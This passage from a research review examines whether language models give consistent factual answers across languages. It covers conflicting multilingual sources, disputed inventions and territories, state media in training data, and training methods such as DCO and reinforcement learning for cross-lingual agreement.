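Restoring the original spelling of names recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost in target languages. This might favour a barrier, since a model can't use the facts it has learned about a name it doesn't recognise, but Piratla and colleagues argue that such a model would guess at random, perhaps anywhere from 1500 BC to the present, and that its error would therefore be biased.

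But a model may recognize a name only some of the time. Suppose it connects the Hebrew spelling of Kreeda Bharti with the Hindi one in 40% of attempts and guesses a year in the rest. If the guesses are spread over many years, 1992 will still be the most frequent answer, and the error will count as unbiased. If the model connects the names in only 2% of attempts, a popular guess will overtake 1992, and the same weakness will count as biased. So "unbiased" describes how the answers are distributed but doesn't explain why. Piratla and colleagues say they don't know what causes the extra variance.

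The effect of script is compatible with their account for the same reason. A different script makes names harder to match, which could flatten the distribution of answers without changing the top one. Bandarkar and colleagues, who estimated the 12- to 13-point drop from a change of script, also noticed that answers to individual questions varied much more between runs in languages with little text. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports the same. But this greater variation doesn't show that the most frequent answer is the same as in the source language. The mixed-language MMLU questions can't show whether it stays the same across scripts, because all five of their languages use the Latin script.

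### Does voting within one language close the gap?

If target-language errors were mostly scatter, asking repeatedly in that language and taking a vote should remove most of them. Results from Diskind and colleagues, who switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking, allow a check of this on facts that appear in both English and Japanese Wikipedia. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

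| Method | Asked in English | Asked in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, reasoning in the question's language | 72.6 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote over 13 such attempts | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| At least one of the 13 attempts correct | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| At least one correct when reasoning once in each of 13 languages | 87.2 | 86.2 |

Voting barely helped in Japanese, and a gap of 17 points remained. The last two rows show that for at least 18% of the questions asked in Japanese, 13 attempts at reasoning in Japanese never produced the right answer, although reasoning in other languages did. If the right answer had been the most likely one in Japanese, with a probability of 25%, 13 attempts would have missed it only about 2% of the time. Some of the extra right answers from other languages must be lucky guesses, but many of these failures look like biased errors, or like cases where the probability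 is spread so evenly that the most likely answer hardly matters.

Combining 13 attempts in the question's language worked better on ECLeKTic's local facts, where it gained 6 points over one attempt, but a single attempt in a language the model chose gained more.

Reasoning may explain much of the contrast with Piratla and colleagues' results. The models they tested normally reason before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does so almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. When it answers a Hebrew question ten times, it is therefore mostly recalling the fact in English. With reasoning switched off, a model asked a question in Japanese has to recall the fact in Japanese, where a different answer may be the most likely one. The barrier would then lie in recalling facts within a language, and reasoning could partly get around it.

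In a similar example from mathematics, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, had two models with 8 billion parameters solve the same problems repeatedly in English, Japanese and Chinese. The most frequent answer within a language was often wrong even though the model had also produced the right one. Choosing among the Japanese answers by also considering which ones appeared in the other languages recovered 63% of the accuracy lost in this way for Qwen 3 8B and 88% for Llama 3.1 8B. Over 95% of the corrections across all three languages depended on support from another language. A model can therefore favour a wrong answer in one language while its answers in another contain evidence against it, though a mathematics problem tests more than recall.

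Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found differences between languages that don't come from random sampling. They gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the sequences of steps the models proposed, such as translating a text and then searching it. In four of the larger models, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised the similarity of two runs in the same language from 0.70 to 0.84, but similarity between languages stayed at about 0.60. If the models favoured the same sequence in every language, less randomness should have raised the similarity between languages too. However, there is good reason to translate a Hindi text and none to translate an English one, so some of the difference in steps would remain even if a model's factual knowledge were the same in both languages.

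Other evidence suggests that wrong answers are usually uncertain. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) measured the entropy of Qwen 2.5 14B's probabilities over the answer options in a multilingual version of MMLU. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads its probability more evenly. It averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. These averages don't show whether the right answer was nearly as probable as the chosen one, and they compare right answers with wrong ones, not one language with another.

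*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) looked at questions of regional knowledge that a model got right in either the original language or English, but not both. The strongest commercial models were right in the original language in 61 to 73% of these cases, and open models in 36 to 61%. If a model were equally sure in both languages, chance would give about 50%. The departures from 50% show that one language often has an advantage, but they would appear whether the model favoured a different answer in the other language or the same answer less strongly.

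The two accounts are easier to tell apart when a question has more than one defensible answer. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and measured the distance between the answer distributions (0 means identical). The average distance was 0.13 for capitals, but 0.41 for people's occupations and 0.40 for their cities of origin. Part of this difference may be random variation, since a person can have many plausible occupations. But when Manev asked Gemma 3 12B in English to answer from the perspective of someone from Germany or Bulgaria, its answers usually moved towards those it gave in German or Bulgarian. The model could produce both sets of answers in English, so language affected which set it tended to give.

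## What do models say when sources in different languages conflict?

Scale can help with facts that appear too rarely in a model's training data or that the model recalls too weakly. It is less clear how scale would help when a Korean text and an English text give different answers to the same question, because a model that had memorized both perfectly would still have to pick one answer or report both.

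### Missing facts and conflicting articles

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, separated missing knowledge from conflicting accounts. Their test, WALDO, has about 12,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. The researchers looked for facts added to one of these editions since 2020 but missing from the English article on the same subject. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then wrote a question about each fact in both the source language and English.

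The model under test receives two articles, one in the source language and one in English. In the missing-fact condition, the English article is unaltered and doesn't contain the answer. In the conflict condition, GPT-5.6 Terra has added a false version of the fact to the English article. For example, the Korean article on the German economy puts East German productivity and income at 85% of the West German level, while the altered English article puts them at 72%.

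The articles stay the same, and only the language of the question changes. Ki and colleagues measure the effect like this:

Preference gap = share of answers with the original fact when asked in the source language − share when asked in English

A large gap in the conflict condition indicates query-language preference, the tendency to follow the document in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues tested each model only on facts dated after its training text ended, and only on questions it got wrong without the articles, so that knowledge from training would not affect the results. That left 968 questions for GPT-5.5 and 5,129 for GPT-4o.

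When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five commercial models showed little or no gap. Three open models with 8 billion parameters had gaps of 12.1 points (Qwen 3), 15.9 (Llama 3.1) and 18.2 (Aya Expanse). When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the language of the question, with an average gap of 55.7 points.

Ki and colleagues tested whether the models distrusted the altered English articles, perhaps because they read oddly. They swapped the roles, so that the English article had the original fact and the source-language article had the false one. The gap reversed direction and stayed about as large. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English, but 20.4% when asked in the source language.

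In another check, on a sample of 100 questions, the researchers added two web pages in each language to the two articles. The table gives the gap in points, always toward the article with the original fact.

| Model | Fact missing from English article, web pages added | Articles conflict, web pages added | Articles conflict, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.7 | 45.1 | 52.9 |
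| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.5 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 47.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 51.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.1 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 68.1 | 56.1 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the gap for missing facts shrank from 8.4 points to 1.3, while the gap for conflicts grew in both tests. With so few questions, the rise to 68.1 could be partly chance, but there is no sign of a fall. Qwen 3 8B and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same gap in the swapped test. The stronger models were better at finding a fact in a foreign-language article, but when two articles conflicted, their answers were no less likely to depend on the language of the question.

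These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models come from different developers and each answered its own selection of questions. Ki and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the commercial models where they could, though comparing the articles before answering might help a model detect the conflict. Each conflict was artificial and involved a single changed detail, whereas real disagreements often come with dates, sources and arguments that a model could weigh. Because the articles were in the prompt, the results also don't show what the models would answer from parametric knowledge.

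For the three open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the source-language answer. It dropped by 28.0 points when the question was in English instead of Bengali, and by 12.6 points when the question was in English instead of French. Much of this difference probably reflects the language of the reply rather than a stronger preference in languages with less text. A model asked in English is unlikely to answer in Bengali script, but a French name or number is often identical in English. Even when nothing conflicted, the probability dropped by 18.3 points for Bengali and 8.4 for French.

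The language of a source can affect the answer too. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) also gave models a true and a false source in different languages. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, sources in languages with plenty of text were harder to override and better at correcting errors. That advantage was much weaker on PopQA, which, like WALDO, asks for facts about particular people and things.

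### Who invented radio?

Disputed inventions show what models do with real conflicts in their training text. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. They gave the models no documents. The table shows how often the answers mentioned some of the claimants.

| Claimant | Associated language | Mentioned in that language (%) | Mentioned in other languages (%) |
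|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65 | 51 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99 | 98 |

Models can add one national hero to an answer without dropping another. They mentioned Marconi in at least 98% of their answers about radio, whether or not the question was in Italian. A Russian reader will therefore usually see both Marconi's name and Popov's, but an English reader may see only Marconi's.

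Only 4.6% of all answers, and 0.8% of those about radio, presented a single inventor as settled fact. Yet about half of the answers about radio in languages other than Russian left Popov out. Some of them presumably described a dispute between Marconi and Nikola Tesla. Two answers can therefore both call the question contested but name different rival inventors.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Models named a single inventor 11.2% of the time when asked simply who invented something, but 3.1% of the time when the question offered two candidates. Language also had a larger effect on the simple questions, where asking in the language associated with a claimant tripled the odds that a model mentioned that claimant. Across all questions, it raised those odds by 80%.

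The amount of text about a claimant doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, the effect of language barely changed. But the length of one article is a crude measure of how much Russian text about Popov a model was trained on.

A model evidently doesn't need to be more capable to mention rival inventors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, both light versions in their families, named just one inventor in 1 to 2% of their answers, compared with 11 to 12% for Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Part of the difference is due to length, because longer answers have room for more names.

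### Borders, wars and national history

Territorial disputes have higher stakes. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, the most widely used dataset of these disputes. It covers 251 territories from an English Wikipedia list, with questions in the claimants' languages about which country each one belongs to. The questions about Crimea, for example, are in Russian and Ukrainian, with an English version for comparison. Models often gave different answers in different languages.

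The answers don't always favour the country whose language the question is in. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models about four East Asian disputes, including one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Answers to questions in Korean often matched Korea's position, but answers to questions in Japanese rarely matched Japan's, and many were neutral or sided with Korea. Japanese is among the languages with the most web pages, so a large supply of text in a language does not guarantee that a model will repeat the position of the country that speaks it.

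Disagreement also tends to be limited to particular topics. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), answers in all the languages agreed almost perfectly about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. But Russian answers to a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu scored only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is full agreement with the consensus of all models and languages. Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on a statement about the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War.

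The broadest study of recent models is by Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. Half of the statements had a pro-Russian framing and half a pro-Ukrainian one. The result for each language is:

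Balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance, which can range from −100 to 100, was negative in every language, meaning that the models leaned towards Ukraine. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin also averaged the balance across each country's official languages. In countries with averages closer to zero, people surveyed tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Such countries also tended to give less aid to Ukraine relative to their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

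Part of this pattern may come from poor comprehension rather than politics. A model that understands a language poorly may give middling scores to every statement, which moves the balance towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. Sango has very little text, and the languages of Laos and the Maldives, two other countries near that end of the scale, have far less than the major European languages. But Russian and Mandarin have plenty of text, so poor comprehension can't explain their results. Asking the models to rate uncontested statements in the same 112 languages would show how much of the variation comes from comprehension.

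### How state media reaches the answers

Governments can affect what a model learns in a language by controlling what people publish in it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or circulated. Long passages from these articles appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in the collection.

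The researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, so the same articles would probably matter less if a developer mixed them into the full training text.

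The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers about China in Chinese and English. These are the shares of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was the more favourable one:

| Developer | Smaller or older model (%) | Larger or newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3: 68.8 | Claude Opus 3: 88.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6 | GPT-4o: 84.0 |

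Waight and colleagues write on a companion website that the pattern "scales with model size". The larger models were clearly no closer to giving the same answer in both languages. But the percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. If a model's answers vary a lot and its Chinese ones are only slightly more favourable on average, chance will often hide the difference in a single comparison. A steadier model with the same average difference will show it nearly every time. Larger models tend to give steadier answers, so the percentages could rise with model size even if the average difference did not.

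The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more prompts in its language tended to produce flattering answers about its government, compared with prompts in English. This is only a correlation, but it seems to have held across several model generations. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the newer tests, unlike the earlier ones, leave out questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results cover a narrower set of questions.

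Chinese developers also have to follow rules on politically sensitive content, which can affect a model's answers in any language. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats these rules as a separate influence from training text. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese but only one in English. If Chinese-language training text were the only cause, the model should have done worse in Chinese. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also finds the effects of language and a developer's region hard to separate, because the region influences the choice of training text, the languages a model supports and the rules it has to follow.

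State media may matter most in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-run or state-funded outlets in the FineWeb collections:

| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Share of those from government-controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
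| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, much lower than the 1.64% found by Waight and colleagues, who counted copied passages on any site. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, so the reach of state media in the other languages may also be greater than the table shows.

Collecting more web text won't necessarily dilute text from government-controlled outlets. In English, these outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent public broadcasters began to block the software that collects pages. State media as a whole still made up only about 0.2% of the English pages.

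Models with a search tool can also find state media when they answer. Li and colleagues tested how such articles affect answers, using BorderLines and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, a question in Russian came with articles only from Russian state media. In the other, the articles came from the state media of every country that claimed the territory. The mixed articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages. But they also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia about whose territory it was, so if Wikipedia is right, the answers became less accurate.

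Models answered least consistently when they read a country's state media in English and then answered a question in that country's language. In this setup, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when asked in the language of the country that controls a territory as when asked in the languages of its rivals. English articles for foreign readers may argue a government's case more forcefully, or English text may sway models more easily. Li and colleagues could not tell which effect was stronger.

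### What would a good answer be?

A consistency score can't show whether a model handles a dispute well unless there is some agreement on what the model should say. Tests of contested questions rely on at least three different views of what it should say.

In Ko's test, a reply passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoids certain phrases associated with the Chinese Communist Party. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages. GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o Mini, did not, so size wasn't decisive. Of the other 15 models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 Max had the same outcome in both languages on every question, and Qwen3 Max failed all of them. Ko therefore overstates the result by describing all 15 as inconsistent.

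A single verdict is easy to check and gives every reader the same answer, but it is hard to decide who should choose it. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An official in Beijing could write a test that marks the opposite answers correct, and a model might pass it just as consistently. This objection is weaker for some questions than for others. Ko asks both who governs Taiwan and which country it belongs to. Observers on either side can agree about who runs the government in Taipei even if they disagree about who should. BorderLines doesn't allow for this distinction, because a model has to name one country as the owner.

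Another view is that a model should give the account accepted where the reader lives. Guey and colleagues see no harm in this as such, since a Russian reader may well want to hear about Popov. But the language of a question does not reliably show where somebody lives or what they believe. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and Arabic is an official language in countries on opposite sides of various disputes. Readers also cannot tell that they would have received a different answer in another language.

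The accepted account may also be the one a government enforces. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on AI models and Chinese censorship, describes a test by the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions. Ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries, even though the requests came from Australia. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Cambodia's king. Greater capability evidently does not stop models from following local restrictions.

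The remaining view is that a model should describe the dispute, and do so the same way in every language. Ki and colleagues favour this when the available evidence can't settle a conflict, and Guey and colleagues recommend it for reference and educational use. It works well for the question of who invented radio, because Popov and Marconi both did important work and the argument is largely about what counts as inventing it. It is less suitable for WALDO, since only one of the two figures for East German productivity is in the original source. Checking that source would be better than reporting both figures, though reporting both is better than silently choosing one.

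The main risk is false balance. A government can create the appearance of a dispute by publishing enough articles, and a model that reports every claim would reward this. More "balanced" answers about the Holocaust in Romania, for example, would not be an improvement. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests how models handle distorted accounts of the past, tries to avoid false balance by using widely accepted scholarship to label some accounts as factual and others as revisionist. It doesn't claim to provide a single authoritative history. Somebody still has to judge which scholarship is widely accepted, but readers can examine and challenge that choice.

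Checking whether two descriptions of a dispute match is also harder than checking whether two verdicts do. Matching descriptions should name the same claimants, agree on undisputed facts such as who controls a territory, and give each claim a similar standing. Even the choice between "rejoined" and "annexed" for Crimea can change the meaning. How often Guey and colleagues' models mentioned each claimant covers only part of this. Those rates also show why agreement alone is a poor target. A developer could make the answers about radio agree by having the model mention Popov in every language or by having it stop mentioning him in Russian, and both changes would get the same consistency score.

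## Can training for agreement do what scale does not?

A developer who wants more consistent answers may not need a larger model, because further training on questions in several languages can change how an existing model answers. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) directly compares such training methods on two models with 7 billion parameters, the mainly English OLMo 2 and the multilingual Qwen 2.5.

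PolyFact contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, with a four-option question about each in 12 languages. In an early version, a program with no factual information scored 70% by picking the option that was most often correct in other questions. A model that learned this shortcut could have ruined the comparison by appearing consistent, because the shortcut works in any language. The researchers redrew the wrong options, which cut the program's score to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

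### Four methods on the same facts

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer in each language separately. CM-Align, an earlier method, uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) brings the model's answer probabilities closer together across languages.

Von Rad and colleagues added a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more probable. For each fact, the model produces eight sets of answers, with one answer per language in each set. The reward for a set is:

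Reward = right answers − 0.5 × answers that match none of the options + 1 if all 12 are right

A set with nine right answers, two wrong options and one unusable reply scores 8.5, while a perfect set scores 13. Training favours sets that score above the average of the eight sets for a fact. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that fact. By this formula, the method can't help a model that always answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Bengali, because it needs at least one correct Bengali answer to reinforce.

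The table shows each model's scores before training and how much each method changed them. Accuracy is the average over PolyFact's 12 languages. Free-form accuracy is the share of KLAR questions the model answered correctly without answer options, in the seven KLAR languages included in training.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | RankC | Right in all 12 languages (%) | Same wrong answer in all 12 (%) | Free-form accuracy (%) |
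|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before | 44.4 | 0.573 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.0 | −0.006 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +1.2 | +0.059 | +4.7 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +0.016 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.4 | −0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 51.2 | 0.624 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.6 | +0.033 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
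| DCO | +5.4 | +0.059 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +0.011 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4.8 | +0.016 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 |

No method comes first on accuracy, consistency and free-form answers together. Supervised fine-tuning gains the most accuracy in both models, but in OLMo it doesn't make the answers more consistent. DCO gains the most consistency, but Qwen's free-form answers get no better. (With four options, two unrelated rankings have a RankC of about 0.38, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones on BMLAMA.)

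Before training, OLMo often replied with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the gain from reinforcement learning to fewer such replies, so the free-form gains are probably not mainly due to better recall. Reinforcement learning raised OLMo's accuracy over all 17 KLAR languages from about 18% to 25%. Liu and colleagues had measured 38% for OLMo 2 7B without this training, on much the same questions, but they accepted any reply that contained the right name.

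The researchers also say that reinforcement learning narrowed the spread between OLMo's strongest and weakest languages, which is true only in relative terms. Chinese accuracy rose by 55%, from 9.8% to 15.2%, and English accuracy rose by 17%, from 62.9% to about 74%. The gap between them grew from 53 percentage points to about 58.

Continued pretraining, which means more training on ordinary text, did worse. The researchers used about 235 million tokens, mostly from talks translated into several languages. RankC rose by 0.013 in OLMo and fell by 0.012 in Qwen, while free-form accuracy fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. The researchers also tried three other methods after continued pretraining, and each gave worse free-form results than when applied to the original model. Parallel text might still help during the main training run, where there would be far more of it and the model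 could learn new facts from it.

### How DCO combines two languages

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* introduced DCO. Its objective rewards a model for giving answers that the original model considers probable in another language, and penalises it for moving away from its original answers. For languages A and B, the training loss in A is:

Loss in A = distance from the original model in A − β_A × average log probability of the answers in B

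The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is lowest when:

New probability in A = (original probability in A × (original probability in B)^β_A) ÷ sum of the same product over all answers

The formula for B is the same with the languages swapped. DCO trains the model towards these probabilities directly, which takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step. If β_A × β_B = 1, the model ranks the answers in the same order in both languages after training.

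Suppose a model gives 1992 a probability of 80% in Hindi and 40% in Hebrew, and gives 1986 the rest. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.32 for 1992 and 0.12 for 1986, so 1992 gets 73% in both languages. The Hindi answer prevails because the model was more certain in Hindi, and the calculation doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

Training for agreement can still raise accuracy, because models tend to be more certain when they are right. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Qwen 2.5 14B was right 72.5% of the time in English and 58.1% in 11 other languages. Combining the languages perfectly would give 77.0%. After training for agreement, the model reached 76.5% in English and 67.7% in the others.

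The largest gains were on BMLAMA, where Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy outside English rose by 14 points and its RankC with English by 0.16 after training on other BMLAMA questions. When von Rad and colleagues trained the same model with DCO on PolyFact and tested it on BMLAMA, accuracy rose by only about 2 points and RankC by 0.005. Most of the improvement seems to depend on training with the same kind of question.

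The gains transferred more easily between subjects. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on 390 questions about high school microeconomics raised its RankC by 0.10 to 0.11 in anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. But the questions in those subjects also had four lettered options, so the model may have learned to choose letters more consistently rather than to share facts across languages.

### Is it worth more than a larger model?

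*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* reports results for two model sizes in each of four families, so the effect of DCO can be compared with that of scale. For each family, the table shows how much DCO changed the smaller model's multilingual MMLU score, averaged over 11 languages, and how much better the larger model scored without DCO.

| Smaller and larger model | RankC with English: DCO | RankC with English: larger model | Accuracy outside English: DCO (points) | Accuracy outside English: larger model (points) |
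|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +0.11 | +3.4 | +5.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B | +0.11 | +0.09 | +2.3 | +15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B | +0.09 | 0.00 | +1.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 14B | +0.08 | +0.05 | +2.0 | +5.4 |

In all four model families, training with DCO improved agreement more than moving to a larger model did, but the larger model improved accuracy more in three of them. The difference in accuracy is especially large in Gemma. A small model trained with DCO can therefore be at least as consistent as a larger one while being much less accurate.

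On BMLAMA, DCO improved both measures more than scale did. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy outside English by 18 points, while the 12B model was 5 points more accurate than the 4B model without DCO. But little of the BMLAMA gain carried over from PolyFact, so this is weak evidence that training can replace scale for factual questions in general.

### English or all languages as the standard

Another way to reward agreement is to compare a model's final answers. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this for mathematics. They took 1,000 English problems without using the solutions, had the model translate them, and sampled 32 answers to each in every language. The reward for an answer is:

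Reward = log (share of the reference answers that give the same result)

The reward is −0.22 if 80% of the reference answers match and −2.3 if 10% match. The reference answers can be the model's answers in the same language, in English, or in all the languages combined.

These are average scores on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, for two sizes of Qwen 2.5:

| Reference answers | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) |
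|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| Same language | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| English | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| All languages | 40.9 | 59.6 |

English works slightly better for the 7-billion-parameter model, which was at least 18 points stronger in English than in any other language before training. Elhady and colleagues still prefer using all languages, since English won't be the strongest language in every model or subject.

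The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored about 59%, higher than the untrained 14-billion one at 55.2%. But training raised the 14-billion model to 76.9%, a bigger gain than either smaller model made. In this case, training for agreement added to the benefit of scale instead of replacing it.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from agreement. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of the French problems, barely more than the 1.5-billion model's 48.1%, although it was far better in English. That looks more like a problem with the format of its replies than with its mathematics, and Peter and colleagues found that the way software extracts answers can distort MGSM scores. Another method, which trains only on English reasoning and doesn't reward agreement, brought the same model to 75.6%, though it used about three times as many tokens per answer.

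Mathematics also suits this kind of reward unusually well. A correct method gives the same number in every language, while wrong answers tend to differ, so the most common answer is likely to be right. This is less likely for a fact the model learned in only one language.

### Steering a finished model

Prompts and direct changes to a model's activations can also shift its answers. Letting a model choose its reasoning language, or adding the original name to a question, improves agreement without training. Manev tried to make a model's English answers match its answers in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

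Manev first compared four models: Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. Averaged over the models, the distance between answer distributions ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Manev then tested the interventions only on Gemma.

The simplest was a prompt telling the model to answer as a typical person from Germany, Spain or Bulgaria would. Activation steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations while it answers:

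Steering vector = average of (activations with the target-language answer − activations with the English answer)

The remaining method trained a small add-on to the model to prefer the target language's answers. The table shows how far the English answers were from the target-language answers on subjects where the two had differed.

| Target language | No intervention | Prompt | Steering | Trained add-on |
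|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The prompt worked best in all three languages, but each row is based on only about 25 subjects, and none of the Spanish changes was statistically significant. Steering also affected facts that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved answers further from the target language's on 182 ordinary subjects and closer on 36.

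These results don't show that the answers became more accurate. Manev designed a procedure for judging correctness but evaluated the interventions by how closely the answers matched. The prompt even instructed the model to rely on what a typical person in the country would consider correct, which could include common local misconceptions. When a question has several right answers, the model may swap one for another. For example, a question about the chess champion Boris Spassky's citizenship has two right answers, because he was a citizen of both Russia and France.

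### Correcting a single fact

A developer who discovers that a model states something false may want to change only that fact. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a change made in English doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages. They edited six facts in BLOOM-3b, for example making it answer that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, and then compared the scores of the true and false answers.

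After the edit, Microsoft's share of the two companies' combined score was 81% in English, 88% in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. Before the edit, Spanish and Vietnamese had a RankC with English of about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for Hungarian and Greek. The other five edits followed the same pattern. The names were spelled the same in all five languages, so spelling can't explain the pattern. But Hungarian and Greek were not among BLOOM's official training languages, which may explain both their low consistency and why the edits failed there.

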